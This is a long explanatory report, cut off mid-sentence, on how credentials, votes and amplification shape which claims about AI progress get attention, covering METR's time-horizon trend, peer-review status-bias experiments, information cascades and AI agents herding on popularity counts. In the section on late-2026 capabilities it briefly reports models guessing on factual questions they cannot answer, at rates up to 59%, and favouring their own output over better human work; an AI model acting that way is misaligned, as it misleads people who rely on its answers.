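# Which claims about AI progress get attention: credentials, amplification and the assessment of prominent critics

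## How claims about AI progress reach readers

Researchers, company executives, forecasters and sceptics make public claims every day about what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what it will never do. Most of these claims are read only by a small circle. The few that reach a wide public, whether true or false, do so through some mixture of credentials (public marks of standing, such as a professorship, a prize or a well-known employer) and amplification (repetition by accounts, sites and outlets that spreads a claim beyond its first audience).

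One widely circulated claim about AI progress began in 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, usually on the site arXiv. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually half the time. The researchers found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and perhaps faster recently. Curator accounts, social media accounts with large followings that regularly post other people's new papers, can bring a chart like METR's to people who never open arXiv, though how much they add to a paper's readership is hard to measure. Aggregators, sites such as Hacker News or Hugging Face's daily papers that rank links by votes or editors'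 choice, reach people who don't follow particular accounts. METR's graph acquired the nickname "the most important chart in the world", which ErnestScribbler (2026) quotes in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* before analyzing the chart critically.

By November 2026 MIT Technology Review was covering an update to METR's chart, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarized that coverage. According to the summary, the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, though four is closer to METR's later estimates. The summary also repeats the magazine's remark that people often misread the plot because its measures are complex. Reporters like to include an outside expert, and the summary has a comment from Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to become a professor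 at Berkeley. An adviser drafting a briefing for a minister may well see the claim at about this distance from its source, as one sentence about AI doubling every few months, without the qualifiers "software tasks" and "half the time".

### Timeline claims, limit claims and claims about the present

A timeline claim is a statement about when AI will reach some level of ability. Events can settle such a claim if it includes a date and a measure, but few do. The METR employee who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave both. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this forecaster expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The forecaster soon abandoned this estimate as too low, because Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about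 12 hours and solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

Then in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, so the abandoned forecast now looks fairly accurate. But METR had moved to new, harder tasks in the meantime, and 27 hours on one set of tasks need not equal 27 hours on another. Even a carefully specified claim can therefore be hard to judge right or wrong. Vaguer claims are harder still to judge. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace "in 2026 or 2027", which nobody can show to be wrong before 2028.

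A limit claim is a statement that AI, or one kind of AI, cannot do something or will stop improving. A claim that no language model can do a task is easier to refute than to establish, because one clear success refutes it, while any number of failures show only that the models people tried, with the prompts they used, did not do it. Establishing it requires an argument about the method itself, ideally a proof. Much of the dispute is therefore about wording, such as whether a model that writes and runs a program to solve a problem has solved it, or whether a language model combined with a search procedure is still a language model. A claim that AI will stop improving needs a date and a measure, as any timeline claim does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, is associated mainly with limit claims.

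Claims about a present capability should be the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the system can try it, but the result depends on how the capability is defined and which tasks are chosen. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. A reader with a stricter definition could reject the conclusion without disputing anything the model did. Mollick's first example is a video that the model made from a single prompt. This shows that such a result is possible, but to show that it is usual, someone would have to draw a fair sample of tasks and have experts grade the results.

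### What credentials certify

Several kinds of credential appear in arguments about AI. They certify different things, but none shows that a person has been right about where AI was going. Academic rank means that colleagues judged a person's research good enough for the post. Prizes recognize past discoveries, often from decades earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks that began in the 1980s. Citation counts show how often other researchers refer to a paper, including those who think it is mistaken. People who work at a leading laboratory can see models that the company has not released, which professors usually cannot, but they also have a stake in the company's success. Eminence in another field, such as neuroscience, linguistics or economics, may be directly relevant to the question or may only make the speaker seem more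 authoritative.

Useful work also comes from people who show no credentials. The pseudonymous user ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis of METR's data on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where it initially received three points and no comments. One post is weak evidence about why some work is overlooked, but anyone who relied on names and vote counts would have missed this one.

### Why readers need filters

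Readers rely on names and votes because they cannot read everything. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The last figure is about 1,345 papers a day, which would take more than twenty-two hours to read at one minute each.

AI is partly responsible for the flood of papers because it makes them quicker to write. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. It called the cap a stopgap while it works out better rules and tools. Gault (2026) quotes the site's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate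 amount of the volunteer moderators' time. Growth has been steepest in arXiv's AI category, which Avasthi (2026) says grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives the same multiple for all of computer science, which looks like a mistake similar to the one that changed seven months to four.

Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours volunteers can spare, when AI tools now let a researcher get from question to result in days. That is a fair complaint about the cap as a rule for authors. The cap also does little to help readers, because it limits papers per person and still leaves tens of thousands a month to choose from. An earlier change relied more openly on authors' standing. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an existing one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, so a kind of credential now helps filter papers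 before readers see them.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

When two well-qualified people disagree about AI, a reader may be unable to judge the technical dispute. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice in this position can ever have good reason to trust one side over the other, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help.

Readers comparing experts can start with the experts' own arguments. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can check. Most of what matters in a technical dispute is esoteric. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI does in practice, giving horizons at an 80% success rate that are 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times longer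 than Google's. Few lay readers could say whether those quantities are comparable, but lay readers can notice whether the other side answers the objection and whether the answer gets a reply. Goldman thinks that when one expert keeps producing rebuttals and the opponent never does, this is some indirect sign that the first expert knows more. The sign is weak because a practised debater can look well informed through polish alone, which podcasts and television reward.

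Agreement from other experts is the second kind, and here Goldman offers a small piece of probability theory. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, $X$ the fact that one expert believes it, and $Y$ the fact that another does too. The weight of their joint support is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

If an expert endorses claims like this 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false, the expert's endorsement doubles the odds that the claim, $H$, is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.4 is 2. A second expert who is just as reliable and checks the claim independently doubles the odds again. But a follower who repeats the first expert nine times out of ten, whether the claim is true or false, leaves the odds unchanged, because 0.9 divided by 0.9 is 1. Ten thousand such followers also leave them unchanged.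 By this reasoning, when hundreds of accounts repost a preprint based on its abstract, they add no support beyond that of its authors.

Two analysts have independently checked METR's time-horizon trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than the step from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results carry weight because either analyst might have found that the trend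 was an artefact. However, the checks are only partly independent, because both use METR's data. If METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, every reanalysis will have the same distortion. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would test this.

The third is appraisals by other experts, among which Goldman counts credentials. People who award a degree or a post are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. A credential is therefore also a form of agreement, and it carries over any mistakes the certifiers share. If most machine-learning professors of some period were wrong about neural networks, their doctoral students' degrees did not protect against the same mistake.

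The fourth kind of evidence is each side's interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public when METR's November update came out, and an executive there gains if investors believe in fast progress. A critic whose newsletter subscribers signed up for criticism also has a motive to keep criticising. When both sides have a motive, this evidence may not show which to trust, and it is even harder to use when a whole research community gains by talking up its results.

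The last kind of evidence is a person's track record, meaning all of their checkable past claims and how each turned out. Goldman suggests that it may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement can change over time from esoteric, which only experts can assess, to exoteric, which novices can assess too. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether it happens. A forecast of a 24-hour time horizon works in a similar way. Because it picks one value from a wide range, it is stronger evidence about its author than a correct yes-or-no answer would be, though it is still only one forecast. Readers also needed some knowledge of METR's methods to see why its outcome was unclear. The same difficulty applies to the whole list, because readers need a little of the expertise they lack to use it well.

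### Epistemic trespassing

Goldman's novice at least knows which people count as experts on the question, but with AI that is often unclear. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) describes thinkers who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. The standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and serious disease, against the findings of medical researchers. For Ballantyne, expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A person has it in a particular field at a particular time, so a prize does not extend it to other fields or later years.

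Some questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One example is when AI will replace radiologists. A pioneer of neural networks may know better than anyone how fast image recognition is improving but know little about what radiologists do all day, how hospitals buy equipment or who is liable for a missed tumour. A radiologist who answers "never" has the opposite gap. On such questions, nearly everyone who sounds confident is trespassing on a field outside their expertise, including people inside the AI laboratories. Ballantyne accepts that they may look into the matter but objects to firm opinions. Someone who sees that they lack the other field's evidence or skills has reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a defence for trespassing.

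Ballantyne considers three defences of judging questions outside one's field and finds that each is seldom available. The other field may have nothing relevant to offer, as with astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of that. The outsider's own evidence may settle the question, though then it is odd that the debate continues. Or the outsider's skills may transfer, as they sometimes do. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. But psychologists have also found that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people tend to believe their skills have transferred when they have not. This last defence looks sound for Fithian's paper, because whether a straight line fits METR's data is a statistical question whatever the data are about. Statistical training would not, however,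 make someone an authority on when AI will run a company.

Others think Ballantyne is too strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers acknowledge, but also need a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion asks who gets to draw the boundaries. That objection is especially strong for AI forecasting, which doesn't belong to any settled discipline. It is probably safer to use Ballantyne's idea to ask which parts of a claim the speaker's expertise covers, and to discount the rest, whether the speaker is an enthusiast or a sceptic.

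### What AI can do in December 2026

On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. In an update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. Their original estimate was seven months, or a little over threefold each year. The same update reported weaker results on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

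AI's progress in mathematics has been abrupt, and any claim that original mathematics is beyond AI is now false. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Also on 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version that a computer can check, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

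AI models have been less successful at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks can mislead here because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train for the test.

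Models also differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October results, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Whether "AI still makes things up" is a fair description in December 2026 therefore depends a good deal on which model the speaker means.

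## How names and early votes change what people judge good

Readers who choose what to read by the author's name or the number of votes rely on other people's judgment. This saves time, but those people may have relied on the judgment of others too. Sociologists and economists developed theories about the effects of this well before anyone ranked preprints by upvotes, and researchers have since tested much of that theory in experiments with scientific papers, pop songs and online comments.

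### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have much will receive more. One of his examples was Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics. Rayleigh's name had gone missing from a manuscript, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. Once the committee learned who had written it, "the paper was found to have merits after all" (quoted in Simcoe and Waguespack, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, 2009).

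The committee showed status bias, which means judging the same work differently because of who made it. Merton was also interested in how such judgments accumulate over a career. Under cumulative advantage, early attention brings more attention, whatever the quality of the work. Simcoe and Waguespack point out two ways this can happen. Each success may improve a scientist's reputation without changing the work, or it may bring money, collaborators and useful comments that make the later work better. The second possibility makes the effect hard to study, because after some years the favoured scientist may really be doing better work.

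Cumulative advantage can arise even when nobody misjudges anything. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far, a process called Pólya's urn. The first paper's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. So half the time, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, purely because of the order in which the early ones arrived.

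### An information cascade in numbers

People also treat other people's choices as evidence. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that this can lead sensible people to follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. Such a sequence of choices is called an information cascade.

Suppose a new preprint is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and people read it one at a time. Each reader forms a private impression that is right two times in three, then publicly endorses or dismisses the paper. Later readers see these verdicts but not the impressions behind them. A reader whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin to decide.

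If the paper is in fact sound, the first reader endorses it with probability 2/3. The second reader endorses it too if their own impression is good. If it is bad, they have one piece of evidence on each side and toss the coin. The probability that both endorse the paper is

$$\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{5}{9},$$

and the probability that both wrongly dismiss it is

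$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{2}{9}.$$

In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the first two readers disagree and their verdicts cancel out, so the third reader is in the same position as the first.

A third reader who sees two endorsements will endorse the paper too, even if they have a bad impression of it and would have dismissed it on their own. The first endorsement makes the odds 2 to 1 that the paper is sound. The second multiplies those odds by only 5/4, because it may have come from a coin toss. The reader's bad impression halves them, leaving 2 × 5/4 × 1/2, or 5 to 4 in favour. A third reader with a good impression would also have endorsed the paper, so the fourth reader learns nothing from the third verdict and reasons in the same way, as does every later reader.

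The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer two times in seven, or about 29% of the time, which is little better than the 33% for one reader alone. If 101 readers had instead written down their impressions before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The crowd does much worse than that because nearly all of its readers' information stays private.

Suppose the first speaker is famous and readers believe this person is right four times in five, so that the speaker's endorsement is worth odds of 4 to 1. No ordinary reader's impression can outweigh that, so the cascade starts immediately, and the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the speaker. If the reputation is accurate, that is one time in five, which is better than the cascade among equals. If the speaker is no better than anyone else, it is one time in three.

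Cascades in this model are also fragile. A million endorsements amount to odds of only 5 to 2, so a single reader with clearly better evidence, such as someone who has rerun the experiment, can reverse a cascade if the others know how good that evidence is. This kind of correction is possible for a claim about what a chatbot can do today but mostly not for a forecast for 2035, so a cascade behind such a forecast could last for years.

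### One paper under three names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested for status bias by varying which author's name reviewers saw on the same finance paper. The paper had two authors from the same university. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the experimenters assigned them at random, institution by institution, to versions that showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

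The main comparison used 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to read the paper.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Rejection at this stage usually matters, because 93% of the papers that this journal sends back for revision eventually appear in it.

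The reviewers gave Smith's version higher marks for whether its figures and tables were appropriate, even though both versions had the same ones. A Nobel laureate's name is reasonable evidence about things a reviewer cannot see, such as how carefully the researchers handled their data, but the reviewers could see the figures and tables for themselves. Huber and colleagues attribute the higher marks to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for every particular. Expertise didn't protect against it, since heavily cited reviewers responded to the names on the paper about as much as others did.

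The experiment used one paper in one field, and its two authors differed in prominence about as much as two authors can. The reviewers also knew that their reports would be used in a study of peer review, though not how the experiment worked. It is less certain that an unknown name hurts a paper than that a famous one helps. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review the paper were milder, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name. Smith's advantage remained when the invitation named him, and 38.5% of the people who answered that invitation accepted it, compared with 30.7% for the anonymous one.

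### Hiding names at conferences and journals

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how names affect reviews of ordinary submissions, where most authors are neither laureates nor complete unknowns. They ran the experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining, and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. Single-blind reviewers could see who the authors were, while double-blind reviewers could not. Each of the 500 papers was meant to get two reviewers from each group.

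Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind scores as a measure of each paper's quality and estimated how much seeing names and affiliations changed the reviews. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with an even chance of a favourable review would have a 62% chance with a famous author and a 68% chance with an author from one of the companies. Two of the three experimenters worked at Google, one of the companies that benefited from this largest bias.

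Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Reviewers who could see authors' names volunteered for 22% fewer papers than those who couldn't, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. This makes the result for scores harder to interpret, because a reviewer who chose a paper for its authors may differ from one who chose it for its title. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it could not measure the effect on final decisions.

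Names are only one of the things that make reviews unfair. Even among reviewers who saw no names, the correlation between two scores for the same paper was only 0.38. In an older and more notorious study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published papers from prestigious departments and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognized three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not also resubmit papers under the original names, and papers often fail a second review whoever wrote them. When a leading machine-learning conference sent some submissions to two committees, the results implied that a new committee would pick only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers again.

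Another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared reviews from before and after the switch. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance decisions hardly changed, probably because most of the prestigious authors' papers were good enough to be accepted without the higher scores. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since other things change from one year to the next. A simpler analysis that assumed prestige had a linear effect also found none.

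Sun and colleagues also tested whether hiding names had made selection worse, as it should have if names helped reviewers recognize good work. They counted citations to the rejected papers over two years. Papers rejected under double-blind review received fewer citations than those rejected when names were visible, which suggests that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers when they could not see names. But the researchers acknowledge that reviewers may instead have become harsher on unusual ideas, which often take longer to collect citations, once they could no longer see a trusted name on the paper.

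*The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) examined a milder intervention in a much larger sample, 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals. IOP Publishing encouraged authors to remove their names from submissions, without checking whether they did, and introduced the policy at different journals at different times. The policy raised acceptances by an estimated 5.6% for first authors whose work nobody had yet cited and lowered them by an estimated 4.6% for those with up to 100 citations. The estimated 2.2% drop for the most-cited group could easily be chance. These effects are small compared with those for Smith and Inoua, but many names remained visible, since only 19% of the most prestigious authors chose to hide theirs.

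Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, found little evidence that an author's university or country affects how scientists rate an abstract. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate one, changing only the author's university and country. Any average difference in ratings between a high-status and a lower-status American university was probably under 0.3 points on a 16-point scale, and it stayed small among participants who passed a check on what they had seen. This suggests that a prestigious affiliation by itself adds little once someone is reading carefully. It doesn't contradict the result for Smith and Inoua, because these scientists had nothing at stake and saw no famous person's name. Nielsen and colleagues also note that scientists may still skip papers from less prestigious places without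 reading even the abstract.

### Names as a way of getting read

A clerical shortcut at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, made it possible to study that earlier stage. Anyone may submit a proposal there, and an email announces each one. From 2000 to 2003 the task force received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages. When the clerks who wrote the emails were busy, they replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." Readers could still see every name by opening the proposal to its first page.

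Simcoe and Waguespack analysed 3,719 proposals from individuals, counting authors who had chaired one of the task force's working groups as high-status. Of the proposals without a chair, 5.5% became official publications. The rate was 10 percentage points higher when a chair's name appeared in the email, but 6.6 of those points disappeared when "et al." hid the name. Proposals that arrived in a rush might have been worse anyway, so the researchers used those on which "et al." hid only non-chairs' names to estimate how much of the drop had other causes. In the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), they attribute up to three-quarters of the gap between high-status and low-status authors to the visible name.

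Attention seems to be part of the explanation. Proposals came up on more mailing lists when the email showed a chair's name. Hiding names made no difference for proposals that working groups had more or less commissioned, which participants had reason to read anyway.

Only 127 proposals had a hidden chair, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear whether people were responding to the office or to what they knew of the chair's work. When Simcoe and Waguespack analyzed both together, hiding an author's publication record still reduced the chance of success, but hiding the chair's title no longer did. Readers may have been using names as shorthand for a track record, which is more sensible than deferring to a title.

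Simcoe and Waguespack used a test from the economics of discrimination to find out whether the attention was deserved. If reviewers were favoring chairs, the chairs' published proposals should have turned out worse than other people's. Later standards cited the chairs' proposals more, though that could also be deference. US patents, whose writers have less reason to flatter anyone at the task force, cited both groups about equally. The results for academic articles were mixed, with some sign that they cited chairs less. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names carried information about quality. Even so, a proposal that more people discuss has more chance to improve before publication, so some of the quality may have come from the attention.

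### False popularity in songs and comments

A vote count can direct attention even without a well-known name. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw the songs without download counts. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds", which showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the same songs could gain popularity independently in each world.

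Visible counts made the hits bigger. They also made the hits harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity, as an aggregator does. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

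In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then reversed the popularity counts for 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs recovered in the long run.

A high download count might make people think a song is better, or it might only make them more likely to play it. Lynn (2016) notes that marketing researchers disagree about whether popularity affects perceived quality. The Music Lab data mostly showed the second effect. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that the counts influenced which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Most people who see a headline about AI never take the equivalent step of reading past it.

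On discussion sites, a single early vote can change how later readers rate a comment. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment with 101,281 comments on a social news site, some of which received one false upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by an average of 25%. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The researchers found this herding in discussions of politics, culture and business but could not detect it in those about information technology, so the 25% figure may not apply to AI stories on Hacker News.

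### Whether AI agents follow the herd

AI systems now search the literature for researchers, and they see the same citation counts and popularity lists as human readers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted Music Lab to find out how they respond. A thousand agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were shown the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, without the authors' names. Each agent chose which articles to read in full. Half the agents saw nothing about other agents' choices, while the rest were divided into five communities of 100 and could see how many earlier agents in their community had picked each article.

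Agents who saw the counts chose fewer articles, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3, and their choices were more alike. Their five communities together picked 73 different articles, compared with 90 for the independent communities. In a typical community with counts, about 13 articles accounted for 80% of the choices, compared with about 23 in a community without them. The communities with counts also differed more from one another, as the worlds in Music Lab had. But the overall ranking of the articles was nearly the same with and without counts (a correlation of 0.95), so in this first experiment the agents mostly concentrated their choices on articles they would have favoured anyway.

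In a second experiment, Chupilkin took 20 articles of middling popularity and set up pairs of ten-agent communities. In one community of each pair, a random half of the articles started with five false selections, and in the other community the remaining half did. Agents chose an article 14.45% of the time when it started at zero and 60% when it started at five. The gap did not shrink as more agents made their choices.

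This is a very large effect, though the set-up favoured it. The first agent in each community saw fives beside ten articles and zeros beside the other 104, a starker contrast than a reader would meet on a real site. The agents were also copies of one model reading the same abstracts, so an earlier agent's choice gave the next one little new information. In the cascade example, people begin with independent private evidence, which makes it reasonable to learn from a crowd. Chupilkin tested a single model at a low reasoning setting and had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from the study whether AI agents herd more than people do. The result is still a reason to be cautious about any reading list that an AI system compiled while it could see popularity counts.

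### From papers and songs to claims about AI

None of these experiments concerned a public statement about how fast AI is advancing. The conference studies come closest, but their judges were specialists who had to read the work and fill in a form. People scrolling through a news feed have no such duty, which should make names and counts more influential. But a name helps only if people recognize it. In the experiment with Smith and Inoua, Smith's name in the invitation attracted heavily cited researchers more than others, presumably because they were more likely to know who he was. A machine-learning professor famous at conferences may be unknown to most newspaper readers. Experiments that show the public the same claim with different source labels test the effect of names directly, as randomized trials of tweeting papers do for promotion.

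The findings about attention probably carry over best. Names mattered at the internet task force when there was too much to read and stopped mattering when people had another reason to read a proposal. At the rate of September 2026, arXiv's readers face about 9,400 new papers a week, more than a hundred times as many as the task force's readers did. A preprint from a well-known laboratory very likely starts with an advantage there, and the company effect that Tomkins and colleagues found also suggests this. Choosing what to read by name favours optimistic claims when laboratories make them, but it also helps a famous professor who says that AI has hit a wall.

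The findings about belief are harder to apply to claims about AI. A song's popularity can be a reason to listen to it, because people like to know the music their friends know, but popularity does not make a forecast come true. People also sometimes share claims about AI to mock them rather than endorse them, which the cascade model leaves out.

A famous name can still be good evidence, as the patent citations suggest and the cascade with a reliable first speaker shows in theory. How the person became famous determines what the name is evidence of. Smith's earlier papers are a fair guide to whether another of his finance papers is competent, and a neural-network pioneer's earlier papers are a fair guide to their next one on neural networks. Ballantyne's warning about trespassing applies when authors write outside their own field. By Goldman's reasoning about followers, shares that a claim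 owes to its author's fame add almost no support of their own, so readers who treat them as further evidence count the name twice.

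## Whether promotion on X and aggregators makes AI papers more read and cited

A paper by unknown authors can still reach readers if someone with a large audience posts it. Papers shared by aggregators or curator accounts on X (formerly Twitter) tend to be cited more than other papers. The effect of the promotion itself is harder to determine, because good curators pick papers that would have done well anyway.

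### Two curator accounts

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found only two curator accounts on X that share new preprints, AK (Ahsen Khaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 different papers, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. Half of the posts came within a day of the paper's appearance on arXiv and 95% within a week, so the curators did not wait to see which papers other researchers cited.

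Weissburg and colleagues then matched each shared paper with a control, a paper that neither curator had shared but that resembled it on nine traits. The year, the conference or journal, and whether the paper was free to read had to be identical, though the last had no effect on the matching because all the papers were free to read. The two papers also had to fall in the same broad bands on five traits: the number of authors, the first author's citations and h-index, and the highest citations and h-index of anyone on the paper. (An h-index of 20 means that a researcher has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The ninth trait was the topic. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and an algorithm paired papers so that these lists were as similar as possible.

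Controls were found for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. AK's papers had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls, and Komatsuzaki's had a median of 31, compared with 12. The abstract describes the shared papers' medians as "2-3 times higher", but the ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, so it overstates the result for AK, who shared most of the papers.

The matches vary in quality. In a random sample published by Weissburg and colleagues, a paper on whether language models know when they are inventing references is matched with a control on finding evidence for language models' answers, which seems fair. But a study of how much training data language models memorize is matched with a control on data augmentation, which means enlarging a dataset with altered copies. Memorization became a legal and safety issue after ChatGPT came out, so the memorization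 paper would probably have drawn more citations than its control even without Komatsuzaki's promotion. The researchers also lacked reliable data on where authors worked, so a paper from Google could be matched with one from a little-known university if their authors' citation records fell in the same bands.

### A correction based on review scores

Matching can only deal with traits that someone has measured. To allow for the rest, Weissburg and colleagues used the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They reasoned that a better paper should get both more citations and higher scores, whereas a post on X should affect only the citations. Any gap in scores between shared papers and controls would then reveal a difference in quality that the matching had missed, and they could subtract it:

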